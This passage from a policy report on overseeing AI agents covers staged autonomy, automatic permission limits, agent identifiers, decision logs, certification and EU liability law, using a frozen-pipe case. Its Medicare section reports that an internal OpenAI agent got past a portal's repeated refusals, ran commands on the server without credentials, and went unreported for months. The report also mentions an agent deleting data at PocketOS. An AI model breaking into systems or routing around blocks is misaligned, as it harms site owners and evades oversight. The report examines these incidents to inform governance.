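| 2 | Make changes that an engineer approves | 3,000 changes with no harm in later measurements; engineers catch most planted errors | A type of harmful proposal that nobody had foreseen |
| 3 | Make small changes alone in 20 cells, within fixed limits | Three months without serious harm; successful rollbacks and drills | A failed rollback, a breached limit, or a new model or tool |
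| 4 | Make the same changes across a region, with an engineer watching | Regular renewal of the same evidence | The same, or staff who can no longer run the network without the agent |

As with the household agent's tests, even if none of 300 proposals is harmful, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 20 harmful changes a day for an agent that makes 2,000. The second stage's 3,000 changes take 30 days at 100 approvals a day and lower that limit to two a day if none is harmful. Even two a day may be too many for a whole region, so the third stage covers only 20 cells.

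An engineer's approval isn't evidence that a change was good. If reviewers approve nearly everything, 3,000 approvals may show only that they were tired. The operator has to check measurements taken after the changes and plant some known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge warns that artificial failures can make the people monitoring a system distrust it, so the operator should tell reviewers that it plants errors and, afterwards, which ones they were.

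If an agent is already doing damage, reducing its autonomy should not have to wait for a meeting. The agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Claude Code has a rule of this kind. According to Anthropic, after its automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. But by then the user may have been working for hours, and the testers refused few dangerous commands late in a session. A pause or a fresh reviewer would make this fallback safer.

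An operator can also lose the ability to go back to having people approve every change. For an agent that makes 2,000 changes a day, this would take 13 reviewers. An operator that has kept only two would have to slow the agent to about 320 changes a day or return to older automation. It should know which it would do before it reduces its staff.

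## Responsibility: agent identity, records and the law

When oversight fails, somebody has to find out which agent acted, why it acted and who is responsible for the harm. An identifier can show which agent acted, and good records help explain why, but only law or a contract can determine who pays. After the deletion at PocketOS, nobody doubted which agent had done it or which commands it had run, but this doesn't settle whether PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic or Railway should bear the cost.

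### Identifying an agent and the person behind it

A product name is not enough to identify an agent, because thousands of households may run the same software with different instructions, notes and tools. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) therefore proposes an identifier for each instance, such as one chat session.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds identity binding and certification to the identifier. Identity binding verifies a person or company and links them to an agent, much as a registry links a licence plate to a driver. An agent is not a legal entity, so a victim needs someone else to hold responsible. Certification attaches claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use, and gives others a way to verify them.

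Existing methods only partly identify agents and trace their activity. An OAuth token can show a bank whose account an agent is using, but it can't link the agent's activity there to its activity at a shop, or link a helper agent to the agent that created it. Internet addresses are unreliable identifiers because they change and several users can share one. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers, carried only by selected outputs, that connect an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that deployed it.

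An identifier is useful only if other parties recognise it. A grid company's agent that deals only with other agents could refuse to deal with any that lack an identifier. Chan and colleagues point out that an ordinary website would find this harder because it also serves traditional programs, which have no such identifiers. An attacker could exploit this by leaving the identifier off its agent.

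Traceable agents also raise privacy concerns. Identity binding requires someone to collect information about users, and thieves can steal that information. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity can endanger people's safety, hinder whistleblowers and discourage new ideas. If a household's agent uses one identifier at the pharmacy, the bank and the grid company, those companies could combine their records into a profile of the household. A leaked activity log would also help attackers pick targets.

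One partial solution is a trusted intermediary that holds the user's name and reveals it only for a good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. An agent could also use a different identifier with each company, but then only the intermediary could tell that the same agent had cheated several of them. Its records would therefore be valuable to both investigators and thieves. The case for identifiers is strongest where an agent can do a lot of harm. *IDs for AI Systems* gives financial transactions as an example, and control of physical equipment seems similar. The case is much weaker for an agent that only reads public web pages.

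### Reporting harm and undoing it

Identifying an agent's owner does not repair the damage the agent caused. Chan and colleagues propose incident reports and rollbacks as forms of redress. Banks already void fraudulent payments, and a rollback system would extend this to agents' other actions. For example, two people could let their agents trade on the condition that an independent monitor cancels the deal if one agent manipulated the other.

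Merchants may resist rollbacks, because they can't plan around sales that customers might undo. Easy rollbacks could also make developers and users careless, since someone else would bear the consequences of their mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance with premiums and deductibles to discourage this. Physical damage usually can't be rolled back, so the victim needs compensation instead.

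Incident reports help because a company that runs an agent often cannot see what the agent does to others. Chan and colleagues want both agents and people to file them, which would require filters against floods of false reports. Some civil society groups already collect reports of AI incidents, but no government or company has to respond to these reports. Companies also fear for their reputations, so confidential reporting, as in aviation, would make them more willing to share what went wrong. But a victim who wants compensation needs to know the company's name.

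### What it takes to reconstruct one decision

Suppose a couple go away for a week in January and tell their heating agent to "keep the bill low while we're away". Two days earlier, the agent's provider had replaced its model with a newer one. On a night when it is −12 degrees outside, a pipe freezes and bursts, and the water does €18,000 of damage. The log reads:

> 22:04. Home agent set heating to off. Command successful.

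Like the procurement agent's log entries, this one leaves out the reason. An investigator would need at least these records:

| Record | What it might show here |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The provider changed the model two days before the couple left |
| Instructions | The couple's request, and the provider's own standing instructions, which gave no minimum temperature |
| Data the agent read | A forecast of −12 degrees, a hall temperature of 16 degrees, and a note that the couple dislike high bills |
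| Permissions | The agent could turn the heating off completely, without approval |
| Tool calls | One command to the thermostat, and no request for the temperature in the loft |
| Results | The thermostat confirmed the command, and the agent did not check the house again until morning |

The last four rows could come from different companies, whose clocks and formats may not match. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the Five Eyes guidance warns about this kind of problem. An organisation may be unable to tell which component's action caused an incident, or may find that the agent never kept a full record of its decisions.

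Even complete records don't show why the model acted as it did, and its later explanation may be no more reliable than the "confession" at PocketOS. An investigator can still run the old and new versions of the model many times on the same inputs. If the new version turns the heating off in 30 of 100 runs and the old one in 1 of 100, the update very probably made the agent more dangerous. This test works only if the provider still has the old model and the stored inputs are complete. It also can't recover facts that no sensor measured, such as when the pipe began to freeze.

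Keeping such records puts the couple's privacy at risk, because they would show when the house was empty and what the couple wrote to their agent. The provider therefore has to protect the records and eventually delete them, but the right time to delete them is not obvious. According to Crowell & Moring, a clause proposed for US government purchases of AI would require contractors to keep logs for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data, but a dispute over a burst pipe can last much longer.

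### TM Forum's certification

Network operators are more confident in their AI than their records justify. In a survey by TM Forum and IBM, 72% of communication providers believed their AI capabilities were trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence, according to TelecomTV. At least about four in five of the confident providers therefore had none. The survey asked about AI capabilities in general, so the figures may differ for agents. Both organizations have a commercial interest in reporting such a gap, and IBM sells AI governance software.

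TM Forum announced its Trustworthy AI Governance Certification in October 2026. Operators have to produce evidence of controls in four areas (policy, people, process and platform) and show how well the controls work. The scheme also defines levels of trust. Guy Lupo of TM Forum says many operators have written policies but cannot measure whether they follow them, for instance by detecting when a model's performance drifts.

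TM Forum developed the scheme with Accenture. ServiceNow, Amazon Web Services and ten founding operators support it. TM Forum announced that Accenture's head of responsible AI has joined the board that guides the forum's work on AI and data. TelecomDrive's *Kaniz Mahdi joins TM Forum's AI and Data Mission Board* (2026) reports that a technology director at Amazon Web Services has also joined. Accenture and Amazon can therefore influence a standard that their customers may pay them to help meet. This overlap is common in industry standards, but it makes independent checks more important.

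Chan and colleagues cite a discouraging precedent in TRUSTe, later called TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't do the checks it claimed to do. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. A buyer should therefore ask how many applicants TM Forum's scheme has refused. A certified operator should also be able to reconstruct a decision that the buyer picks at random.

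### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The website is separate from the system that holds patients' records. OpenAI took almost three months to tell the government, and the case became mainly about disclosure.

The agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it turned to the Medicare portal after failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file.

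Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". The agent's behaviour was more worrying than the damage, because Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the website had repeatedly refused the agent's requests before it found a way around the blocks.

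| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security problems |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
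| 19 September | The offices of the prime minister and other ministers learn of the breach, as does the AI Safety Institute |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing |

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took about 54 days to document the breach and another 29 to send the email, and the news then took nine days to move through the government. A duty to report within a few days of discovery would have removed most of the 29 days. OpenAI could have shortened the 54-day delay only by noticing sooner what its agent was doing.

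At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information", The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports. The Norwegian operator Telenor likewise wants its suppliers to tell it about weaknesses before a repair is ready, so that it can take other precautions, TelecomTV reports.

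Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). An agent identifier might have helped the portal's staff recognise the visitor, but only if they were looking for it. OpenAI had kept the records but had to search them afterwards. By October it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

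OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to do so, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Fifteen days before the breach, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026) had published advice on how government bodies should monitor, interrupt and stop agents. But the advice was for agencies that run agents themselves, so it did not help with another organisation's agent.

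On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government wants to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require AI companies to report serious incidents quickly and let outside experts test their systems. Under the bill, a new regulator could impose large fines.

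A parliamentary committee has since made 46 recommendations, which are not law either. One would stop regulators from penalising companies based on information they have to report about possible unauthorised activity, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Regulators could still investigate independently. This could make companies report sooner, but in a case like the Medicare one, where the victim might never have noticed, the company's own report may be the main evidence. The committee also calls for accountability when agents do work that people or companies would otherwise do.

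### Rules in other countries

Companies that make or use AI agents can be liable under the ordinary law of contracts, negligence and defective products. *AI Identity* (2026) claims that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents, which is roughly right only if it means laws written specifically about agents. The European Commission withdrew a proposal for separate AI liability rules in 2025.

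In the United States, liability depends mostly on state law. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Claimants still have to prove the rest of their case. Federal work on agents consists largely of standards and purchasing rules, including NIST's agent initiative.

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective goods, but it is unclear whether this covers standalone software. Another law requires makers of connected consumer products to state how long they will provide security updates. In a voluntary framework published in January 2026, Singapore asked organisations to limit agents' powers in advance and keep people accountable for the agents. In May, three Chinese government bodies issued a policy that sets out safety principles for agents and promotes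 their rapid adoption, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

### Three EU laws

The European Union has no law specifically about agents either, but three of its laws cover much of what an embedded agent can do.

| Law | Purpose | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Safety duties for AI systems, with the strictest for "high-risk" uses | 2 December 2027 for safety components of critical infrastructure |
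| Cyber Resilience Act | Security of connected products and software | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for people harmed by defective products, including software | Products that enter the market or service after 9 December 2026 |

Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure. Such systems must log events automatically and allow human oversight, and their providers and operators must keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, its provider must report the disruption within two days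 of learning of it. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them.

The agent at the pumping station described earlier might not count as a safety component, because its task is to save electricity and a separate switch protects the pipes. So keeping an LLM out of safety functions can also exempt a company from the Act's strictest duties. But the 2024 text also covers components whose failure endangers people or property. A water company that relied on the agent alone to keep the pressure safe could hardly claim the exemption. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI, but this right doesn't apply to critical infrastructure.

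The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a weakness in their product, and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours. This rule would not have covered the Medicare breach even in Europe, because the weakness was in the government's website and not in OpenAI's product. The Act will also require makers to supply security updates separately from new features where this is technically feasible. An owner could then fix a security hole without accepting a new model.

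### Who pays for the frozen pipe

The AI Act's high-risk rules probably don't apply to the couple's heating agent, because one house is not critical infrastructure. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't help much either, since nobody attacked the thermostat. The couple's best option for compensation is a claim under the Product Liability Directive.

Anyone claiming compensation under the directive has to show that a product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove that a company was careless. Software counts as a product even if it runs in the cloud. The directive covers damage to their home and furniture, but not to the defective product itself or to property they use only for work.

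| Party | Main argument against it | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | Its update made the agent more likely to turn off the heating in a frost | The thermostat or the couple caused the damage |
| Device maker | Its thermostat let a command switch off the frost protection | The thermostat was safe, and the maker never agreed to the connection with the agent |
| Model developer | Its model was a defective component | The defect came from the provider's design or instructions |
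| The couple | They ignored a warning or disabled a safeguard | They made an ordinary request that the provider should have foreseen |

The agent provider has the weakest position. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they sold the product, but this defence fails if the defect comes from a software update under their control. The provider could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that would be hard to believe, because the provider could have tested the new model with a cold forecast and an empty house.

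The thermostat's maker can also be liable for the agent's mistakes if it sold the thermostat and agent together or approved the connection. Merely making a connection technically possible does not count as approval. But if the thermostat would normally have kept the house above 5 degrees and the agent could disable this safeguard, the couple can argue that the thermostat was defective.

The model developer is harder to hold liable, because it made no promise about how its general-purpose model would handle heating, and the provider chose the model and wrote its instructions. The case against the developer would be stronger if it had replaced the model without telling the provider. Courts have not yet applied the new rules to a case like this, so they may not accept these arguments.

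The couple aren't defendants, but their compensation can shrink if their own fault contributed to the damage. Ignoring three frost warnings on their phones might count as fault, though asking for a low bill is unlikely to.

Records affect the outcome too. If the couple present a plausible case, a court can order the companies to disclose their relevant evidence. If a company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. Even if a company kept no records, the court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the couple show that it is likely. Running the same inputs through the old and new models would help them show this. The couple generally have three years to sue from when they learn of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, so a provider that deletes its logs after six months may also lose the evidence for its own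 defence.

The member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If their country is late, the couple can't rely on the directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it where they can. A thermostat from 2024 normally stays under the old rules, which date from 1985. But if a later update substantially modifies a product, the product counts as new from that moment. The couple could argue that a new AI model is a substantial modification, and the provider would probably disagree.

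If several companies are liable, the couple can claim the full €18,000 from any one of them and leave the companies to divide the cost. The companies' terms of service cannot remove this right. If the water also ruins the ceiling of the flat below, the neighbour can claim from the same companies, even though she never bought the agent. Whether she can also claim from the couple depends on national law.
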